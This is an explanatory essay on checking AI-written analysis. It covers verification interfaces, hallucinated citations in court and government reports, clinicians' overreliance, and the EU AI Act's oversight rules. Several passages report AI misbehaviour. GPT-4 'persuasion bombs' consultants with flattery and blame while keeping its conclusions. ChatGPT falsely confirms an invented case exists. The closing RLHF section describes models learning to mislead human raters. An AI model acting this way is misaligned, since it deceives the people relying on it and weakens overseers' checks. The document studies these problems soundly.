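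The manager's choice belongs in the last row. Her hospital will decide about appointment letters once, the decision can wait a week, and nobody has measured how often the tool is wrong about such questions. She would do better with a page that gives the evidence for and against texts, letters and a mixture of the two. If the tool can only produce recommendations, she can write down her own answer, and what would change her mind, before she opens the briefing.

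## How to make the evidence quick to check

The manager still has to check that the briefing's claims are true, whether it recommends text reminders or only lists the evidence for and against them. Tools can speed up this checking, but most help with only part of it.

### Following one claim to its basis

Take the claim that hospitals that switched to text reminders cut missed appointments by 38%, and suppose this time that it has a genuine source. Checking it takes four steps:

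1. Find the source. The citation leads to a study of twelve clinics.
2. Find the passage. Page 9 reports that among patients who had agreed to receive texts, missed appointments fell from 13% to 8%.
3. Compare the wording and the figure. The fall is 5 ÷ 13 = 38%, so the figure is right. But the study covers only patients who agreed to texts, and the briefing doesn't mention this.
4. Judge the inference. The clinics went on sending letters as well, so the study doesn't show what happens when texts replace letters.

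The problems appear only at the third and fourth steps, so knowing that the study is real and on topic isn't enough. In a similar example from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum cites a calculus textbook that covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums. Language models also have trouble with this distinction. When six of them judged citations independently, 263 of their 378 split decisions were about whether a source was relevant, most often where it was on the right topic but the facts didn't match.

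Each kind of tool helps with different steps:

| Tool | What it shortens | What it leaves to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Citation to a whole document | Finding the source | Finding the passage, comparing, judging the inference |
| List of best-matching passages | Finding the source and the passage | Noticing if the right passage is missing, comparing, judging the inference |
| Link from each claim to its passage | Finding the source and the passage | Comparing, judging the inference |
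| Highlighting of doubtful text | Choosing which claim to check | All four steps |
| Display of disagreement between repeated answers | Choosing which claim to check | All four steps |
| Visible calculation steps | Comparing a calculated figure | Checking the inputs, judging whether it is the right calculation |
| A model's explanation of why the claim is right | Seemingly all four steps | Checking the explanation |

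### Full document, passages or a model's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three of these tools. They had 162 Americans check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers created the wrong answers by asking a model for plausible errors, then editing them to match the correct ones in format and detail.

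One group got the full article. Another got the three paragraphs that a standard search formula ranked as the best matches for the answer, based on shared words. The third got a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy, all answers | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
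| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy, wrong answers only | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Accuracy, right answers only | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows are rough calculations from the averages, using:

Accuracy on wrong answers = (overall accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

People worked fastest with the model's explanation, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw the explanation were significantly worse at catching wrong answers than either of the other groups, and just as confident in their judgements. By another rough calculation, sensitivity (d') was between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups, while the decision criterion was −0.35 with the article, −0.07 with the passages and −1.15 with the explanation, so the explanation mostly made people readier to accept answers.

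Speed doesn't make up for this. At these rates, someone who worked for an hour would catch about 17 errors with the full article, 26 with the passages and 17 with the explanation. (The times cover only correctly judged answers, so these figures are approximate.)

Irons and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. They measured trust only after the task, so acceptance may have shaped trust. Participants' trust in the supporting information had almost no relation to acceptance.

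The comparison put the language model at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they used the same model that had extracted the answers and instructed it to justify them. It still sometimes objected to a wrong answer. A model asked to look for errors might do better.

The passages have limits too. Accuracy on simple answers, such as a location, was similar in all three groups. On lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than people with the explanation. They also did somewhat better than people with the passages, though that difference could be chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on. Matching by shared words can also miss the right paragraph, for instance if the briefing uses "missed appointments" and the study uses "non-attendance".

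Irons and colleagues also excluded articles where participants hadn't opened the supporting information, so their results only cover cases where people looked at the evidence. But people in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened a link in only about a quarter of cases.

### Links from each claim to its passage

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) put an AI summary of a medical note beside the note. Pointing at a claim in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. GPT-4 wrote the summary, divided it into claims and matched each claim to a passage.

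Twenty people answered questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors. With the links, 28 of 40 answers were correct (70%), compared with 5 of 40 (12.5%) without them. The links also cut the time taken from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. The effect on accuracy is very large, though its exact size is uncertain with so few answers. The questions were deliberately tricky, and the notes were only about 300 words long. Readers without links would presumably take much longer with a 60-page report.

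The links can be wrong. Doctors reviewed 159 links and found that 12 were incorrect and another 18 slightly misrepresented the note. The model creates the links after writing the summary, so a link shows possible support for a claim rather than the claim's source.

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, found that links can also hide errors. They had models mark the key facts in a question and use matching colours wherever the answer relied on them. The models were from 2024. Sixty-three students then judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, with up to two minutes for each:

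| | With coloured links | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Links exposed errors in one study and hid them in the other, probably in part because the errors were at different steps. In the medical summaries, the claim often contradicted the note, so anyone who saw the two together could notice the error. An arithmetic answer can copy every number correctly from the question and then combine them wrongly. The colours show only that the numbers were copied correctly, but this makes the whole answer look well supported.

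More detailed links don't necessarily change what people do, either. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits an AI's answer and the research papers behind it into claims and evidence. It shows which of the answer's claims lack support and which of the papers' claims the answer leaves out. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit AI-written text. They trusted the AI less than when they had ordinary citations, but they changed about as much of the text, and they found the display cluttered and the task tiring. The amount of editing is a crude measure, since correcting a wrong figure may take only two keystrokes.

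### Highlighting doubtful text

The simplest way to highlight doubtful words uses the probabilities a model assigns as it writes. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* used this formula:

Uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its pieces)

If the model writes "38%" in two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the uncertainty is 1 − √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.40. A darker red behind a word means higher uncertainty. This measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the claim is true. Uncertainty can be high when the model could have written either "fell" or "dropped", and low when it repeats a common misconception.

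In the experiment, 192 people answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model that was wrong on half of them. People who saw the word highlights agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty information. A third group saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about each. This group opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for the group that saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Neither display significantly changed accuracy, which was about 65% in all three groups.

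The reduced checking fits a warning in *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty about separate stretches of text. Readers may reasonably assume that someone has checked the unmarked text when nobody has. A designer can reduce this risk by labelling the unmarked text "not checked" and never using green or ticks for it.

A tool could also rank doubtful passages by priority. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with 18 people and linked each passage to information for assessing it. Their tool made checking more efficient and reduced perceived workload compared with plain confidence cues. We can't tell from these results whether people found more errors.

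### Showing where repeated answers disagree

Another way to find doubtful claims is to ask the model the same question several times. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method called SelfCheckGPT, in which a second model compares each sentence of an answer with several new answers to the same question. If the first briefing gives 38% and the others give 22%, 41% and 30%, the figure is probably unreliable. A tool could show the manager all four figures.

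Comparing a model's repeated answers can miss a mistake that the model makes every time. *SpanUQ* reports that uncertainty based on consistency is lowest for confident fabrications, where every answer repeats the same false claim. Readers most need help with these errors because the wording gives no sign of them.

A model's answers can become more consistent without becoming much more accurate. On one set of arithmetic problems, a method from Nguyen and colleagues made a model's answers more consistent, and its SelfCheckGPT score improved from 44.6 to 36.2 (lower is better). But accuracy rose by less than one point, and the share of answers containing a fabrication, measured separately, stayed at 14.5%.

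Asking a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two models each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors will get past both. If both learned the same false claim from the same web pages, neither will catch it, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

Displays of inconsistencies between an AI's responses have had fewer user tests than links or highlights. Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings on such inconsistencies as a cue that an answer is unreliable. Srinivasan and Thomason's adaptive tool gave counter-explanations based on them only when users' trust was high, so we can't tell from its results what a permanent display would do.

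### Showing the calculation

A tool can lay out the steps behind a calculated figure so that a reader can check them one at a time. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this with 125 students and school maths problems. A language model labelled the facts, formulas and calculations in each solution and turned them into an interactive display. Some students read the solution as ordinary text, while others stepped through a version with coloured variables, lines of simple code or a diagram.

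Students with the diagram judged 85.6% of solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for those with ordinary text. They also identified the faulty step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1%. They were slightly faster too, but that difference wasn't significant.

Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who marked them all wrong without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. The faulty step is much harder to guess, so the result for finding it is better evidence than the first result that the diagram helped. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the diagram also led students to reject correct solutions.

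Visible steps can mislead when the arithmetic is right but an input is wrong. The briefing's £210,000 saving, for example, is calculated correctly from the wrong number of letters. The maths problems came with all their inputs, but each input in a briefing is another claim to check. A tool should therefore link each input to its source and let the reader change it. If the manager types in her hospital's 90,000 letters, she sees the saving fall at once.

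### Testing an interface with planted errors

A designer can test whether a new display helps by planting known errors in realistic briefings. Experts first confirm that the other claims are correct. The planted errors should cover every step of a check: a citation to an irrelevant study, a link to the wrong passage, an altered figure and a conclusion that doesn't follow. If the tool highlights doubtful text, some errors should be in text it leaves unmarked. The false claims should be as detailed and well written as the true ones, as in Irons and colleagues' study.

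The designer then randomly gives people the old or the new version and asks them to flag any claim they wouldn't rely on and say what is wrong with it. For each claim, the software records whether they opened the source, whether they found the error and how long they took. The results need to include people who never open a source, because the test also measures whether people check at all.

Suppose 40 people use each version, and each person reads 35 correct claims and 5 false ones. These results are invented:

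| | Sources listed at the end | Link from each claim to its passage |
|---|---|---|
| False claims whose source people opened | 50 of 200 (25%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Errors found after opening the source | 30 of 50 (60%) | 72 of 120 (60%) |
| Errors found overall | 30 of 200 (15%) | 72 of 200 (36%) |
| Correct claims flagged by mistake | 42 of 1,400 (3%) | 56 of 1,400 (4%) |
| Median time to find an error | 4 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

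People find more than twice as many errors with the new version. Mistaken flags barely increase, so people haven't just become more suspicious (sensitivity, d', rises from about 0.8 to 1.4). All of the gain comes from more people opening the source. People who open it still miss 40% of the errors, so the designer should next make the claim easier to compare with the source, perhaps by marking the figure in the passage that corresponds to the one in the claim.

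The designer should compare averages per person, because one careful reader may find all five errors and another none. The designer should wait until the end to ask which evidence people used, because asking earlier might prompt them to check. Afterwards, the designer should tell everyone which claims were false, so that nobody uses a planted figure in a real decision.

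## How to organise the review of AI analysis at work

Links and highlights can make each check faster, but the manager still has to decide which claims to check and what to do when a check fails. Suppose the AI tool has now written a full report on replacing letters with texts, and the hospital wants her to approve it. She could review it in seven steps:

1. Before opening the report, write down what evidence would be enough. She might require a study of hospitals that stopped sending letters, and her own hospital's letter count. She also decides what to do with a claim if she can't find its source.
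2. Write down a first answer and the main reason for it.
3. List the claims that the decision rests on. A claim belongs on the list if she would decide differently were it false.
4. Check those claims against their sources, and judge whether each source really supports the claim.
5. Look for omissions. She closes the report, asks someone who runs the appointments desk what could go wrong with texts, and sees whether the report covers it.
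6. Record which claims she checked, what she compared them with and what she found. The record also lists the claims she didn't check.
7. Sign for those checks, not for the whole report.

None of the studies here tested all seven steps together, so this procedure is a judgement based on evidence about separate steps. The reviewer sets her standard before reading because a professional-looking report might otherwise lower it.

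The first answer makes her think before the report can influence her, but she shouldn't treat agreement with the report as a check. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's recommendation matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate, it reinforced the mistake, an effect the experimenters called *false confirmation*. Oddly, time pressure weakened this effect.

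Seeing the AI's answer first isn't always harmful. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and co-workers in which diagnoses were better with AI as either a first or a second opinion than with conventional resources. A manager who is short of time should skip step 2 before skipping step 4.

### Forty claims, four of them wrong

Suppose the report contains 40 claims, 4 of them are wrong, and a check takes five minutes and always reveals an error. If the errors are equally likely to be anywhere, her options compare like this:

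| Claims checked | Time | Errors found on average | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 200 minutes | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| A random 10 | 50 minutes | 1 | 70% | 0.2% |
| The 8 that carry the decision | 40 minutes | 0.8 | 61% | 0.1% |

For the random 10, the chance of missing every error is the chance that all four are among the 30 claims she doesn't check:

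30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 = 30%

The chance of finding all four is the chance that they are all among the 10 she does check:

10/40 × 9/39 × 8/38 × 7/37 = 0.2%

Checking the eight claims is the best choice for someone who has to make the decision, even though it looks worst in the table, because it finds every error that could change her mind. A random sample of 10 would include any given one of them only a quarter of the time, so she could spend 50 minutes correcting minor details and still act on a wrong figure.

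A random sample is better for judging the tool. If the hospital checks 10 random claims in each of 20 reports and finds 20 errors, the tool's error rate is probably between 7% and 15%, though the range is wider if errors cluster in particular reports. The sample is much less useful for judging a single report, because a report with four errors has a 30% chance of passing with none of them found.

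Checking every claim makes sense when any false one could do serious damage, as in a court filing. It also makes sense when someone else will reuse the report for a different decision, which may depend on claims other than the eight that matter to the manager.

She could also check the eight and a random five of the other 32, which takes 65 minutes. If all four errors are among those 32, she has about a 51% chance of finding at least one. She would then have reason to check the rest or send the report back.

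Reviewers miss some errors even in the claims they check. If a check catches an error 60% of the time, checking all 40 claims finds 2.4 of the four errors on average, and the chance of finding all four is 0.6⁴, or 13%. Even a 200-minute review therefore doesn't justify signing a guarantee that the whole report is correct.

### Failures in court

The lawyers mentioned earlier, who submitted six invented citations, were acting in *Mata v. Avianca*. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) sets out in detail who had checked what.

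Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the document. He needed cases showing that an airline's bankruptcy extends the deadline for suing it, and ChatGPT supplied them. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury. LoDuca testified that he had read it "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors. He read none of the cases and relied on his experience of working with Schwartz for more than 25 years.

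LoDuca skipped step 4, then signed as if he had done it. He judged the document by how well it read and by who he thought had written it.

Schwartz did try to check one case, *Varghese*, but couldn't find its full text. Castel leaves open whether this was before the first filing in March 2023 or only before a later one in April. Schwartz explained the failure away: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." A rule written in advance, such as "if I can't find a case, I don't cite it", would have left less room for such explanations. At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist".

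Schwartz said the cases had seemed authentic because they had captions, judges' names and detailed facts. But close reading would have raised doubts even without a legal database, since the legal analysis in *Varghese* was, in Castel's word, "gibberish", and another of the invented decisions cited itself as a precedent.

The lawyers also stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers said they couldn't find them. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had told the truth at that point. He fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

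Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. He had identified 2,334 worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes mostly to better models and tools. The fall could turn out smaller, because he may still find more decisions from the later months.

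Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. The total therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed. It also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and others have prepared with AI. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

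Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

Checking that each cited case exists would miss almost half of the known errors. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, in which 53% were invented cases, 26% were wrong descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Someone has to read the cited decision to catch the last two kinds.

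Analysis from a specialist tool still needs review. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and co-workers in which legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents. The study tested older tools, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

### A government report

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, alerted the media (Fortune, 2025).

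Deloitte admitted using AI and agreed to a partial refund. A revised version of its report, published in October, deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). CFO Dive reports that a department spokesperson later put the refund at more than A$97,000, about 22% of the original contract.

Again, the missing step was checking claims against their sources. Nobody at Deloitte or the department can have looked up every reference, since searching for a paper that doesn't exist would have exposed the problem in minutes. Each organisation may have assumed that the other had checked. If the department had required the record from step 6 before accepting the report, Deloitte would have had to say which references someone had opened.

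Deleting a false reference doesn't finish the correction, because the sentence it supported may be false too. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, describes doctors' work as shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output. Its brief warns that people may not review consistently. They tend to monitor a reliable system less closely, overlook less obvious diagnoses once they have seen a plausible one, and check output less thoroughly when it confirms what they already suspect. AHRQ also warns about *deskilling*, where doctors get worse at a task because they no longer do it themselves. The brief bases these warnings mostly on older automation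 research and doesn't measure how often doctors miss language models' errors.

In one recent trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, presents the trial as a comparison of error-free and erroneous advice. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to one or the other, and the errors were deliberate and clinically significant, according to NEJM Clinician's summary. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

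The doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those whose advice contained errors scored about 14 points lower, and their top-choice diagnosis was right 18.3 percentage points less often, according to a newsletter by Patel. Both groups had AI, so the trial shows how much worse doctors did with flawed advice than with error-free advice. It doesn't show whether they would have done better with no advice, although Patel describes the difference as the effect of AI exposure.

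*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

Giving doctors the sources helps, but doesn't solve the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from an AI system called CORA, judged whether each source supported that answer, and answered again. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, a model from 2025. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

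The results look quite different once we separate the cases where a doctor thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer:

| Doctor's view of the sources | Doctor wrong, CORA right: took CORA's answer | Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one 17 times, and in 15 of those cases they thought a source supported CORA's answer. They had looked at the sources and judged them, as in step 4, so the mistakes weren't due to laziness.

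The data don't quite show that apparent support makes doctors too trusting, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive sources at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the source more generously, and questions with misleading sources may also be harder. The figures for wrong advice also rest on only 48 decisions.

Apparent support was also a useful cue. In the table's cases, CORA was right 121 times out of 144 (84%) when a source seemed to support it, and 50 times out of 75 (67%) when none did. Yet when no source seemed to support it, the doctors accepted its correct answers only about a third of the time. They may have been too sceptical of unsupported answers as well as too trusting of supported ones.

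When the report contradicts something the manager had good reason to believe, she should look for a source that disagrees with the report before she changes her mind, even if she has already found one passage that supports it.

The harm in daily use depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI that reads lung tissue samples and isn't a language model. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Doctors became less accurate by adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 readings, and changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477. Those 12 readings were only 10% of the AI's errors, so these doctors resisted wrong advice far better than those in most experiments, perhaps because they could judge the tissue for themselves.

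Experience also helps, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and co-workers, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

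### Arguing with the model

A reviewer who doubts a claim may ask the AI to justify it, which is quicker than opening the source. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who did this while using GPT-4, a pre-2025 model, to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers, including Kate Kellogg and Steven Randazzo, analysed all 4,339 prompts and the tactics in the replies.

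When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of arguments, including claims about its own credibility. Sometimes it blamed the user, with replies such as "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

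Kellogg, Randazzo and their colleagues call this *persuasion bombing*. The risk is that each reply looks like the result of a check. The consultant asks for evidence and receives figures, but the figures come from the same source as the original claim, so they need checking too.

Walsh's article describes the replies in detail but doesn't report how many consultants accepted a wrong answer because of them. Users also asked for some of this behaviour, since asking a model to justify a recommendation prompts it to give more reasons for it. Newer models may respond differently.

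The researchers advise checking facts outside the chat, as in step 4, and using *judge agents*, separate AI systems that criticise the first system's output. These might find some errors, but a recent court case suggests what can go wrong if nobody checks the output afterwards.

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, a lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the court found 14 of the 60 cases he cited didn't exist. More rounds of AI review won't help much if the reviewing systems only read the brief and never look up the cases.

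### Training, warnings, accountability and second reviewers

Training is the usual response to overreliance. The 44 doctors had 20 hours of training and still did much worse with wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced overreliance, only that it didn't eliminate it. The content of the training probably matters, since Skitka's students followed fewer wrong directives after learning about the kinds of error, but not after being told to verify.

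A hospital should probably train people by having them practise finding errors its own tool has made. Attending a course is weak evidence that someone will check AI output. The lawyer who removed only the quotation marks chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

General warnings have a worse record. After *Mata v. Avianca*, the programmer Simon Willison hoped that publicity would deter other lawyers from making the same mistake. By May 2025, Charlotin's database had 116 cases, and Willison (2025) called his earlier assumption naive. AI use grew over those two years, so publicity may have prevented many errors, but it clearly wasn't enough to stop them.

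Even a personal warning can fail to make someone check AI output. In *Flycatcher*, the judge ordered the lawyer to explain his false citations, and his response contained another one. She warned him that using new technology didn't excuse him from verifying his cases, but he then filed a proposed brief with yet another nonexistent case. In February 2026 she entered judgment against his client because he wouldn't check his citations.

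Courts also hold lawyers accountable by requiring a signature, but LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury without reading a single case. We can't learn from court records how many lawyers check more carefully because they have to sign, since those lawyers rarely appear in them. A bonus combined with immediate feedback reduced overreliance in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, so personal stakes may help, but most professionals don't find out within seconds whether they were right.

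A required signature seems more likely to catch errors if the reviewer signs for specific checks. LoDuca signed a general statement that the document was true, which he could do without thinking about any one case. If he'd had to list each case and the page he had read, he would have had to either open the cases or lie repeatedly. This is an inference, but a hospital could test it by planting errors in reports and comparing how many reviewers catch with each kind of form.

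Punishment can also discourage people from admitting mistakes. Vaquill reports that in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. A hospital should likewise make it safe to report errors that got through, and penalise only people who claim to have made checks they didn't make.

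A second reviewer helps only if they check the work separately. LoDuca and, in effect, the Australian department were second reviewers, and neither caught the errors. In Skitka's experiment, adding another crew member made no difference to errors of commission. If two people each find 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they find 84%. If the second person sees the first one's ticks and accepts them, together they still find only 60%.

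The hospital can keep the reviews separate by hiding the first reviewer's results until the second has finished. It might also give each reviewer a different task. The manager could check the eight claims the decision depends on, while an accountant checks the cost figures and someone from the appointments desk looks for omissions.

### What Article 14 requires

European law also relies partly on awareness. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or prioritise emergency patients, so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias.

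Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as many medical devices.

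A tool that writes briefings about appointment letters probably isn't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it. Where the article does apply, a provider might try to satisfy the clause on automation bias with a notice or a training module. The evidence on warnings suggests this would change little. Overseers also need time to check the output, access to the sources and permission to reject the output.

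Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The checks need to be separate because a second person who only approves the first one's conclusion hasn't verified the match.

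## How to collect ratings that reward accuracy rather than polish

Developers use people's ratings of AI outputs to rank and train models, so those ratings can affect every later answer, whereas a manager who approves a polished but wrong report affects one decision.

### How ratings shape a model

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually works like this:

1. A model writes several answers to the same question.
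2. People say which answer they prefer, or give each one a score.
3. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements, because asking people about every answer would cost too much.
4. The first model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Nobody checks at step 4 whether the answers are true. If the raters at step 2 prefer confident answers, the reward model can learn to score confidence highly, and the first model can learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. Steyvers and colleagues suggested a similar cause for models' long, convincing explanations but didn't test it.

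### Raters miss errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to look for errors in 1,500 outputs, which included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Five models from 2023 had written them, some under hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive. The researchers then checked a subset themselves:

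| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, even though those outputs contained the most. The figures are rough because each comes from about 50 to 60 outputs. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

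The crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but judging by their pay, few seem to have done so. They earned 60p for each pair of outputs, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes checking both outputs for seven kinds of error.

Overall scores reflected accuracy even less. In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, one group marked errors and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. In the main experiment, overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, though this could partly be because better answers also sound more confident.

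Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same quality score. The two models differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that RLHF caused the extra assertiveness.

### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing each of two small models before and after RLHF. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

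Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the text. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The researchers used two reward models for the questions. For the programs, they imitated human raters by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
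|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, human ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose after training, but the models hardly became more accurate. With the second reward model, the readers' own error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they weren't spending less time on the task. One reason may be that the untrained model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, while the trained model's arguments were more consistent. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, contradictions had helped some readers notice errors.

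A later attempt to reproduce part of this result affects how much we can rely on it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that the reward models never received the text that the questions were about, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the text. The model answering the questions received only the beginning of the text, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to find the right answer.

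Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed most of the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from access to the full text.

In the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues replied that many developers also shorten texts to save computing power. They said they had deliberately withheld the text from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long articles.

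That is a fair description of many raters, but it means the experiment tested training on poorly informed ratings, not RLHF in general. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human readers or retrain the programming model, so the original finding that people approved more wrong answers from those particular models still stands. But that finding doesn't show how large the effect would be in a developer's normal training.

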